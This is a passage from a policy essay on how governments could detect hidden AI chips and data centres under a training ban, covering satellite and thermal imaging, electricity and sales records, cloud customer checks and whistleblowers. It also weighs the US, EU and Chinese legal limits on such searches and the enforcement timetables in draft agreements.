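However, Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a permit or a company statement and uses satellite images to confirm it. For example, the *New York Times* alerted Epoch's researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They searched images of Madison County, noticed a large cleared area and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The owner of an undeclared site would be unlikely to announce it, so treaty inspectors would have fewer clues to start from.

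Epoch AI also warns that it could miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and that together they could hold a lot of computing. Even a large site may lack the main clue, which is obvious cooling fans outside. Amazon's standard data centre has none, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

Public coverage is especially thin in China, where the United States would most want to check compliance. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visual guide to Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, because so little can be verified from open sources. Researchers can still learn a good deal once they know where to look. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the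 largest in the world.

Satellites can pass over a country without its permission. Drones and aircraft can show details a few centimetres across and photograph a building from the side, but a government can close its airspace to them. Neither method shows what is inside the building.

### Heat and electricity

Thermal images can show whether a building is in use. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* describes how satellites can detect heat from chillers and substations when a site starts operating. SatVu sells such images, so it has an interest in the claim, but Epoch AI also uses thermal images from drones to work out when data centres are operational. Thermal satellites, like ordinary ones, can observe a site without the owner's cooperation.

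Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's heat output falls in proportion to its power use. A site with 100 H100s gives off about 0.1 megawatts of heat, which is too little to distinguish it from many ordinary commercial buildings.

Electricity records provide a separate clue, if the power company cooperates. A data centre draws a heavy, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a power company could easily notice a 10-megawatt customer but could not tell from the load alone that the customer was running AI. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants have similar loads. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137.

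A site that draws 1 megawatt could be a large hospital, hotel or cold-storage warehouse. The firm with 200 H100s would draw only about 0.2 megawatts. The United States has millions of mid-size commercial customers, so the firm's electricity bill would not look suspicious.

Other physical signals are less useful for searching a whole country. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so they are only useful for confirming a suspicion about a particular site. Internet traffic reveals little because the heaviest traffic in a training run usually stays inside the data centre.

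### The problem of false alarms

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when hidden sites are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million business customers are hidden sites, and that a test of electricity records catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other customers. The test would catch 90 hidden sites, miss ten, and flag about 10,000 innocent businesses. Fewer than 1% of the resulting inspections would find a hidden site.

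A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If officials applied an equally accurate test of this kind to the flagged customers, they would be left with 81 hidden sites and about 100 innocent businesses, so almost half of their inspections would find a hidden site.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power records for this reason, and treat the two as independent. That assumption seems too optimistic. A cold-storage warehouse has a steady electricity load and a lot of cooling equipment, so it could easily look like a data center in both.

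*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests adding hiring and water records, much as banks combine information to detect money laundering. Its author calls the idea very raw. Each extra source could remove some false alarms, but officials would learn more about businesses that had done nothing wrong.

The search is much easier for large sites because there are fewer of them. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that only 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts. If 100 teams each inspected one site a week, they could visit all 1,325 in about three months, whereas checking the 10,000 false alarms would take them nearly two years. The number of large sites must have grown since 2023, but inspectors could still plausibly visit every one they knew about.

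### Sales and bank records

Sales records can reveal small chip purchases as well as large ones, although there may be far more small invoices to check. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because so few companies make the chips and because developers may learn to train models across many smaller sites. Chipmakers, distributors and server companies would all have to open their records.

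Epoch AI has come closest to a public count of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mixed group of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but roughly a million of these 4.5 million chips, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

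Any hidden cluster is probably far smaller. Epoch AI's "other" owners include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and scientific laboratories. One of them, the cloud company CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data centres in operation. A single cluster of a million H100s would need around 1,000 megawatts, which would make it one of the easiest sites in the world to find.

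The true figure could also be higher than a million. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and nobody has followed each chip to a building. A company could keep some of the chips counted as its own at an undeclared site, particularly if its government wanted it to. The totals are also imprecise. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "other" group, which had inflated that group by about a million H100-equivalents, about as many as the remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten use for their limit.

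Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, so more than half may have left no public evidence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies work together to find out how many chips smugglers move and where they go.

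Purchasing records can sometimes reveal clusters too small for satellites to identify. WireScreen, which analyses Chinese business records, found a contract for a 474-node computing cluster at China's National University of Defense Technology, which has been on a US trade blacklist since 2015. The contract was worth about $55 million, enough to buy about 1,800 H100s at 2025 prices. This method works only if the buyer publishes its contracts or an official can obtain them.

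Data centres also contain many specialised components besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that officials could look for hidden sites by checking the records of companies that supply these components.

Banks could report suspicious payments, and two of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how small a purchase it could detect, but prices give some idea. In 2025, 10,000 H100s cost more than $300 million, which would attract attention at most banks, but 16 cost about $500,000, which many businesses spend on ordinary equipment. To find purchases that small, banks would have to check a huge number of payments and would face the same problem with false alarms.

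### Customer checks by cloud companies

A developer can rent computing without buying a chip. WireScreen found that China's Joint Logistics Support Force, a branch of the military, had ordered about $2.8 million of computing time from Paratera, a Chinese company. Since the military received no hardware, investigators had no shipment to trace.

Cloud companies could fill part of this gap by checking who their customers are, who owns those customers and how much computing they rent. These know-your-customer checks reveal who uses known machines but cannot find hidden ones. They also require the company to cooperate and officials to have some power over it, as the US government does over Amazon but not over Paratera.

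American cloud companies may have a lot of rented computing to check. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that Chinese customers could increase China's AI computing by more than 60% by renting a modest share of US cloud capacity. That is an estimate of what is possible, and better customer records would help show whether it is happening.

The checks work on jobs of any size, because a cloud company has to measure even small ones to bill for them. At half their rated speed, 1,000 rented H100s would reach MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and 100 would take about four months. A rule meant to catch both cases would have to track each customer's total use over time. To tell training from inference, the cloud company would have to examine the customer's work more closely.

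### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who build, supply or run a secret data centre may reveal it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective and think governments could set them up within a year, while most of the technical methods they review need years of development. Interviews require access to the staff, which a hostile government may refuse. A whistleblower programme needs only one insider who is willing to take the risk and has a safe way to report.

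*Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article the CIA published in March 2026, makes a broader case for human sources. It predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but also flood intelligence agencies with disinformation and noise, which would make people with direct knowledge more valuable.

Relying on insiders to report hidden sites also works less well as sites get smaller, because fewer people know about them. Suppose each insider had a 1% chance of reporting a site each year, and each decided independently. A site with 500 insiders would have a 99% chance of exposure within a year, but one with ten insiders would have less than a 10% chance. The 1% figure is invented, and the real chance would depend heavily on how a government treated people who talked.

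### Deliberate concealment

Most of these estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a secret site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be hard to conceal. They say the effect of concealment is very uncertain and needs more research. Baker and colleagues also expect inspectors to struggle with well-hidden sites that have strong security.

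Underwater data centers may be less useful for hiding computing than they seem. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that they are a comparatively unlikely way to break an agreement, although some risk remains.

MIRI is more confident about detecting projects that spread training across many small sites. In April, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concluded that a combination of detection methods would make such a project highly unlikely to stay secret. Having more sites does give investigators more chances to find one. But MIRI wants governments to adopt an agreement that depends on this conclusion, and nobody has yet tested the methods against a real opponent.

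### How much each plan needs to find

Whether these tools are good enough depends on how much computing can safely go undetected. The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would take to reach the thresholds of three proposed training bans, if they ran H100s at half their rated speed.

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's draft) | 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues) |
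|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 317 years |

A government enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP could concentrate on large sites for now. Under MIRI's limit, it would have to find clusters that it could not reliably distinguish from ordinary businesses using satellite images and electricity records. The 10²⁷ FLOP limit would also become harder to enforce. If the computing needed to reach a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, in four years 1,000 H100s could train a model as capable as a present-day 10²⁷-FLOP model in under five months.

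The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less worried about small clusters because its proposal has a different aim. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, mainly by locating huge data centres and following customer records. Epoch AI has located far less, 46% of capacity, but it cannot order companies to hand over their records.

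AI Futures Project considered what would happen if China began diverting chips a year before the deal. A comment on the group's *Plan A* quotes its estimate that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Under Plan A, the legal projects would keep most of the world's computing and continue to advance. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with them. Overlooking 1% of the world's chips might therefore be acceptable. Under a halt, there would be no legal projects to outpace a covert one, so missing even a very small share could be dangerous. For example, 0.1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 20,000, which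 at half their rated speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours.

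## Which monitoring tools the law allows

Thermal images and power records are useful only if the law lets officials obtain them. American law makes some monitoring tools easy to use and others very hard, and much depends on whether the chips are in a business or a home.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A court first asks whether officials carried out a search, which usually means they intruded on privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If they did, they normally needed a warrant. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime and name the place to search. The amendment does not restrict private researchers such as Epoch AI.

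### Heat and aerial images

In 1991 a federal agent suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis in his home in Florence, Oregon. Indoor growers use hot lamps, so agents scanned the building from the street with a thermal camera at 3:20 one January morning. The garage roof and a side wall were warmer than the rest of the home. Based partly on this scan, a judge issued a warrant, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

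In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that a thermal scan of a home was a search. Officials presumptively need a warrant to use a device on a home if the device is not in general public use and reveals details that they could otherwise learn only by going inside. The scan revealed only heat, but the majority considered every detail of a home private. The ruling would cover officials who scanned houses for the heat of AI chips, such as the roughly 16 kilowatts that sixteen H100s in a spare room would give off.

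Industrial sites have less protection than homes. The majority in Kyllo distinguished a 1986 case in which the Court let environmental regulators photograph a 2,000-acre Dow Chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. A 10-megawatt data centre is much more like that plant than like Kyllo's home, so officials can probably photograph its cooling equipment without a warrant and may be able to measure its heat too. The justices in the Dow case left open whether officials would need a warrant to use satellites or other equipment that the public cannot get. Companies now sell detailed satellite images, so the argument for requiring a warrant is weaker than it was in 1986.

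### Records held by other companies

In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people generally lose constitutional protection for information they give to a bank or telephone company. Officials can usually get such records with a subpoena, a demand for documents that doesn't require probable cause.

The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. Police investigating robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records without a warrant. The company had logged his phone's position an average of 101 times a day. The justices ruled five to four that obtaining the records was a search, because the records gave a detailed picture of his life.

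In June 2026 the Court applied the same reasoning to bulk requests. According to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), a man had stolen $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and the police had no suspect. They got a warrant that made Google produce anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres of the building from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. They then narrowed the list in two steps, and Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

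In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), five justices held that obtaining this data was a search, and a sixth agreed with the result. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count, but the majority said the protection doesn't depend on the amount. They left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid. That question may matter more for chip searches, because if judges reject warrants that begin with a large group of people who aren't suspected of a crime, officials could not use such a warrant to make a cloud company search all its customers' work.

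Neither ruling gives much protection to a company's chip purchases. Both depend on how much a phone's movements reveal about its owner, and the majority in *Chatrie* contrasted location data with bank records and telephone numbers. Without a warrant, officials can therefore probably still get invoices, payment records and figures for the total computing that a customer rents. A record of where an H100 is installed is also less sensitive than a record of a phone's location, because it doesn't show where a person goes, such as to the doctor.

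Officials would probably need a warrant, however, to see a customer's code and training data, unless a licence made access a condition. The majority compared location records to emails and documents, which people keep on Google's servers but regard as their own, and code and training data seem similar.

Banks must already report suspicious transactions, and since 2022 the Treasury and Commerce Departments have asked them to watch for signs of export-control evasion. An American company that buys 200 H100s for its own use breaks no law, so its bank has nothing to report. To change that, Congress would have to make owning undeclared chips an offence or require reports on large purchases.

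### Electricity records

Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electricity company. It fitted customers' homes with smart meters that recorded electricity use every 15 minutes, and kept the data for up to three years. A residents' group sued. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that collecting the data was a search, because such frequent readings can show what people are doing at home.

The city still won. The judges considered the search reasonable without a warrant because the city wanted to run its grid better and was not looking for crimes. They warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave the police easier access. A court could therefore reject a programme that used smart meters to look for hidden chips, even though the same readings would be lawful for managing the grid.

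Monthly totals have less protection. In 2012 another federal appeals court made an Alaskan utility hand over three specific customers' records in a drug investigation, although the officials had no warrant. The police in Sacramento asked for far more.

### The Sacramento case

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) supplies electricity to about 650,000 customers in and around California's capital. For more than a decade, it searched their records to help police find illegal cannabis growers. Several times a year, police asked for lists of heavy users in whole zip codes, and SMUD also searched hourly readings for suspicious patterns. It passed on more than 33,000 tips, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group whose lawyers represented the customers. If each tip concerned a different customer, SMUD reported about one in 20.

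EFF's *AALN v SMUD* (2025), a log of the requests, includes one from April 2015 for everyone who used more than 5,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in any of eight zip codes. The threshold was 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 and fell over time, according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025). SMUD's analysts admitted that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain such heavy use.

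The same method would find some AI chips. With cooling, an H100 draws about one kilowatt, so seven of them running all month would use just over 5,000 kWh. Sixteen would use about 11,700 kWh, roughly 13 times as much as an average American home. But the police would also visit many large houses that have no AI chips.

Two customers, Khurshid Khoja and Alfonso Nguyen, sued in September 2022 together with a non-profit group, the Asian American Liberation Network. Nguyen, an immigrant from Vietnam, had owned a home in the county for more than 20 years when the police received his usage data, according to EFF. The three argued that the programme broke a state law on the privacy of electricity data and the ban on unreasonable searches in California's constitution. They also said it exposed Asian residents to disproportionate police attention.

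SMUD (2025) replied that it had to share the data when police asked for it. It also argued that the data belonged to the utility, and that customers had consented to some sharing and could opt out of smart meters.

Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled in November 2025 that the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) had broken the privacy law. California lets a utility give customers' data to the police for an "ongoing investigation", and SMUD printed those words on the request form it wrote for the police. The judge found that regular requests for whole zip codes, with no report of a crime, were not an investigation.

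Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) rejected the customers' claim under California's constitution and cleared the city and its police chief. It also found that the Asian American Liberation Network had no standing to sue. The court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) ordered SMUD to stop giving data by zip code to police without an ongoing investigation, and to report within 60 days on how it had complied.

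The case took more than three years. The customers' lawyers went through nearly 100,000 pages of documents and questioned seven witnesses under oath. EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) requests about $2.09 million in fees for them, including a 50% increase on their basic charge. The hearing was set for April. Few people whose data reached the police by mistake could afford such a case alone.

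A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one depended on a statute that California's legislature could change. If officials looking for AI chips asked SMUD to identify every customer with a large, steady load, the same reasoning would probably bar the request. The legislature could instead require utilities to report every site that draws more than, say, 10 megawatts. That would reveal very little about anyone's private life.

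### Inspecting a business without suspicion

Officials inspect restaurants and factories without suspecting anyone of a crime. Since 1967, the Supreme Court has generally required a warrant for such administrative inspections if the owner refuses entry, but the standard for getting one is lower than in a criminal case. A judge can approve the inspection if officials chose the site by reasonable, neutral criteria, such as its type or the time since the last visit.

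Some industries have even less protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had entered a Brooklyn junkyard and asked to see its licence and its records of vehicles. The owner had neither, and the officers found stolen cars. The Court approved the search because junkyards were a closely regulated business. For such businesses, a law can replace the warrant if:

- the government has a substantial interest in the regulation;
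- inspections without warrants are necessary to make it work;
- the law tells owners what to expect and limits when, where and how officials may inspect.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) limited this exception. Los Angeles required hotels to keep information about their guests for 90 days and show it to any police officer who asked. A hotelkeeper who refused could spend up to six months in jail. The Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they had to comply. The hotelkeepers had not challenged the duty to keep records.

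The majority said the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It treated hotels differently partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. Supporters of chip controls could argue that running a large AI cluster does pose such a risk, but a judge would want evidence, and expert disagreement over superintelligence would make that hard to provide.

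A chip law would be safer if it did not depend on that argument. Congress could require owners of large clusters to register them and keep records. Officials could subpoena the records, and the owner could challenge the subpoena before a judge. Officials could also get administrative warrants to visit sites. They might choose sites by size and add a random sample of the rest. If they thought an owner was about to remove the chips, they could ask for a warrant without notifying the owner.

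The 1967 case concerned a home that a San Francisco housing inspector wanted to enter, so officials might try to get administrative warrants for houses too. But they would have trouble finding a neutral reason to choose a particular street. Housing inspectors can choose a neighbourhood because old wiring is common there, whereas clusters of H100s are rare in every neighbourhood.

### Foreign inspectors in private plants

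A treaty with China would probably require inspections by foreigners. The United States has accepted such inspections at private chemical plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international body in The Hague checks that countries are not making banned weapons, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to let that body's inspectors in.

American officials must first ask the owner for permission to inspect, and the owner can refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials can ask a federal magistrate judge for an administrative warrant on the ground that the convention covers the plant. The convention also allows a challenge inspection when one country accuses another of cheating. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

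The law also gives owners other protections. An FBI agent must accompany the inspectors, but staff from the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not, so owners need not worry that these agencies will use the visit to look for other violations. If inspectors take property or reveal trade secrets, the owner can seek compensation from the US government.

Congress could write a similar law for data centres, and routine visits to declared sites would fit it well. Challenge inspections, which Scher and colleagues count on to find hidden chips, would be harder. If China suspected an American building because of secret intelligence that it refused to share, an American judge could not find probable cause. The 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If a chip law did the same, China could reasonably fear that the most suspicious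 sites would stay closed. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the convention's record offers little evidence of how they would work.

### When the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. This applies most clearly to physical seizure. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken raisins from farmers by making them set aside part of their crop, 47% in one year, even though the farmers kept a right to a share of any profit.

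MIRI's draft would probably make the firm with 200 H100s move them to a monitored data centre. If a government agency took charge of the chips, the firm could rely on the raisin case. If the firm could choose among private data centres, keep using the chips over a network and sell them freely, the order would look more like ordinary regulation. A court would then weigh the firm's losses, the expectations behind its investment and the character of the rule. The firm might get no compensation, even though it had to pay for transport and rent.

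If the government banned the chips and ordered their destruction, the outcome would be less certain. Courts often let governments ban dangerous goods without compensating owners. In 2021 a federal appeals court refused compensation to people who had to give up or destroy their bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, partly because federal law already banned machine guns when they bought them. No similar law existed when people bought H100s, so they had no such warning that their chips might be banned.

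Permanent inspectors raise the same issue. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The majority added that governments can usually make reasonable inspections a condition of a licence. Licensing large clusters would therefore be a sounder basis for permanent inspectors than simply ordering owners to admit them.

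Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by offering to pay chip owners from the start. Buying 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices would cost about $3.1 billion. Compensation would also give small owners a reason to declare their chips.

### Europe and China

The European Union limits bulk surveillance more clearly than the United States does. Its Court of Justice has ruled since 2014 that governments generally may not make phone and internet companies store everyone's traffic and location data. In 2020 it allowed governments to order this storage when they face a serious threat to national security, but the order may last only as long as strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. Governments can also order companies to store data on particular groups or places.

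These rulings protect communications data, so they would not prevent a register of large data centres. The EU already has a limited one. Since 2024, owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough to run several hundred H100s, have had to report their energy use each year. Because the aim is to save energy, owners don't have to declare their chips. Sites used only for defence are exempt.

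EU law also treats searches of businesses and homes differently. In competition cases, the European Commission can order an inspection of company premises by its own decision, although some countries require a court's approval if the company resists. The Commission always needs a national court's permission before searching a director's home.

Chinese officials face far fewer limits. The police can approve their own search warrants without a court. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and other laws oblige companies to give security agencies data and technical help. Officials could ask every power company for the names and addresses of its heavy users and visit them, and an owner would have little chance of stopping them in court.

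That would help a Chinese government that wanted to find hidden chips, but it would not reassure Washington, which could not rely on Chinese courts to expose a secret state project. A 2021 Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement agencies without government approval. American inspectors would need China's explicit consent to enter a building, even if Chinese police could enter it easily.

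### Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

Many of these protections assume that the police can wait for some sign of a crime. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that waiting could one day be disastrous. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

He starts from the hypothesis that, if technology keeps developing, some invention will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments gain much stronger powers. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Critics object that nobody knows how to tell in advance which inventions would be that dangerous, so the hypothesis does little to help governments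 decide what to watch. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), suggests that growing complexity could itself cause a collapse, which watching individuals would do little to prevent.

Bostrom also assumes that a few people would use such an invention even if doing so badly harmed them, and thinks they could plausibly number more than one in a million. Critics reply that hardly anyone wants a global catastrophe. The critics may be right, but one in a million is still about 8,000 people worldwide, so the share would have to be far smaller for the danger to be negligible.

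The argument also requires other defences to be inadequate. Bostrom says that secrets leak and that punishment doesn't deter people willing to die. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how few would be enough to cause a catastrophe. His critics point to vaccines and protective equipment, which could stop an engineered pandemic without surveillance. Bostrom also wants governments to speed up protective technology, but doubts that it will always arrive in time.

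He then argues that surveillance could work. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. One objection is that a government might use the system for oppression and still fail to stop the catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a lasting world dictatorship would itself be a global catastrophe, and he put the chance of one emerging in the next thousand years at 5%.

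Bostrom thinks governments could not build such a system quickly enough once the danger was obvious, so they might have to build it beforehand and leave it mostly unused. He acknowledges that this could make oppression more likely, and quotes a warning that it would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands.

Bostrom's conclusion is more cautious than the Panopticon suggests. He says the hypothesis gives governments a reason to strengthen surveillance, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not claim that it outweighs the dangers. In a reply to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom, one reader says Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions. That defence goes too far, because Bostrom also says mass surveillance may be necessary against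 other easy means of mass destruction.

Bostrom's reasoning doesn't yet support searching homes for AI chips. He rejects controls on materials in his bomb example because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere, but AI chips are not. He also doubts that watching citizens would help when governments have their own reasons to build something dangerous, as they may with AI. If better algorithms made ordinary home computers dangerous, his argument and the objections to it would become much more relevant.

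### Safeguards, from a data centre to a private house

A size threshold is the simplest way to protect homes. If registration began at 500 kilowatts, as energy reporting does in the EU, ordinary houses would fall far below it. But MIRI's limit is low enough to cover a few servers in a garage, so officials would eventually have to decide whether to inspect garages.

Warrants protect particular owners, but an independent audit can better show whether a whole programme is worthwhile. After 2001 the US government secretly collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls to look for terrorists. In 2014 a federal privacy board reviewed the programme and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the law behind it was due to expire.

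A chip-monitoring law could combine these safeguards. Auditors could publish how many sites officials examined, how many had undeclared chips and how many innocent owners they visited, and the powers would expire after a few years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date is harder to fit into a treaty meant to last decades, because other countries would worry that the inspections could stop. Congress could let the domestic search powers expire while keeping inspections of large declared sites permanent.

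At a 10-megawatt site, officials could begin with photographs and business records, and a new law could give them regular access to the building. At a private house, they would usually need specific evidence before going beyond ordinary sales records and what they can see with the naked eye. The table applies existing American law to both places, though courts have not yet ruled on most of these tools in a search for AI chips. State law can add limits, such as Montana's right to compute.

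| Tool | Intrusion | Likely yield | Legal status: 10 MW site | Legal status: private house | Possible safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial and satellite photographs | Low | High for large sites, very low for houses | Probably no warrant needed | Ordinary views from the air allowed | Size threshold; limits on keeping images |
| Thermal images | Low for a business, high for a home | Moderate for large sites, low for small ones | Probably allowed, but not settled | Warrant needed | Ban on scanning homes without a warrant |
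| Sales and bank records | Moderate | Good for bulk purchases, poor for small ones | Subpoena usually enough | Subpoena usually enough | Minimum purchase size; independent audit |
| Bulk electricity records | Low above 10 MW, high for homes | Good for large sites, many false alarms for small ones | Depends on state law; new reporting duty probably needed | Detailed readings for police may need a warrant; California bars searches like Sacramento's | Size threshold; published error rates; expiry date |
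| Cloud customer checks | Moderate for identity and usage, high for code and data | Good for known providers | Usage records probably available by subpoena; content probably needs a warrant | Same | Usage threshold; warrant for content |
| Compulsory register | Low for large companies, higher for individuals | High for honest owners, low for smugglers | New law needed | New law needed; hard to justify for a few chips | Size threshold; confidentiality; expiry date |
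| Inspection by American officials | High | High once they know the address | Consent or an administrative warrant, unless a new law validly replaces it | Consent or a warrant, except in emergencies | Neutral selection; right to object; independent audit |
| Inspection by foreign officials | Very high | High at declared sites, uncertain at secret ones | New law needed; the 1998 chemical weapons law is a model | New law needed, and normally consent or a warrant | American escort; protection of trade secrets; compensation |

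## Whether police can enforce the rules

Officials who have lawful grounds to suspect that someone is hiding chips still have to find the equipment, seize it and build a case against its owner. No country has a national register of AI chips, so the closest evidence comes from prosecutions of chip smugglers and from governments that have banned cryptocurrency mining or made miners register.

### MIRI's timetable

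Scher and colleagues set out a domestic search programme in Appendix D of their draft agreement. It starts with the largest clusters, which could reach a banned amount of training soonest.

| Deadline | Clusters officials should be monitoring | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | Owners start reporting; officials go to large data centres to stop anyone removing chips |
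| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | Checks of sales records, interviews with builders and maintenance staff, inspections |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | Investigation of start-ups and research groups; removal of smaller clusters to secure sites |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | Search for the remaining small clusters |

The appendix's timetable conflicts with Article V of the draft, which gives each state 120 days to gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The appendix allows two years to find those between 16 and 100, so someone with 50 chips could be breaking the rules for 20 months before the police were due to find them.

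Officials would compare owners' reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server companies, then visit suspicious sites. For clusters of 100 chips or fewer, Scher and colleagues' plan doesn't use satellites or electricity records and relies more on police work. Officers would run stings by posing as buyers or sellers of chips, and would watch smuggling networks and repair shops, where someone might collect enough chips for a cluster.

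A sting catches people who trade in chips, but it would not catch a company that bought 40 H100s openly in 2024, ignored the deadline and never tried to sell them. Paying such an owner to surrender the chips might work better. Governments could buy the chips outright, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved them into a monitored facility. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price and destroy them.

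Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as only somewhat useful in the domestic search. They suggest that national leaders present reporting as a patriotic or humanitarian duty, and they don't mention cash rewards. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give people who report export violations 10–30% of the resulting fine.

The size of the reward for reporting violations probably matters. In 2024 Iran's state electricity company offered people about $20 for each unlicensed cryptocurrency-mining machine they reported. The next year an official in Tehran estimated that more than 95% of the country's 427,000 machines were still unlicensed.

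### Penalties in the proposals

Appendix D specifies no fine or prison term for an owner who fails to declare chips. Each country would have to decide, for example, whether to treat a university that files its form a month late differently from a company that hides a training run.

Other proposals are more specific about penalties. Al Ramiah and colleagues would fine manufacturers or take away their licences if they exceeded their quotas. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar includes prison terms of up to 20 years.

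Under American export law, a person who deliberately breaks the rules can already be sent to prison for up to 20 years and fined up to $1 million for each violation. Without proving intent, officials can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the sale or bar a company from exporting.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

In June 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate was about 140,000 chips, which would be 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year. Epoch AI later compared its own figures with those from CNAS and ChinaTalk.

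| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 chips (17,000–772,000) | None | 169,000 chips (66,000–440,000) |
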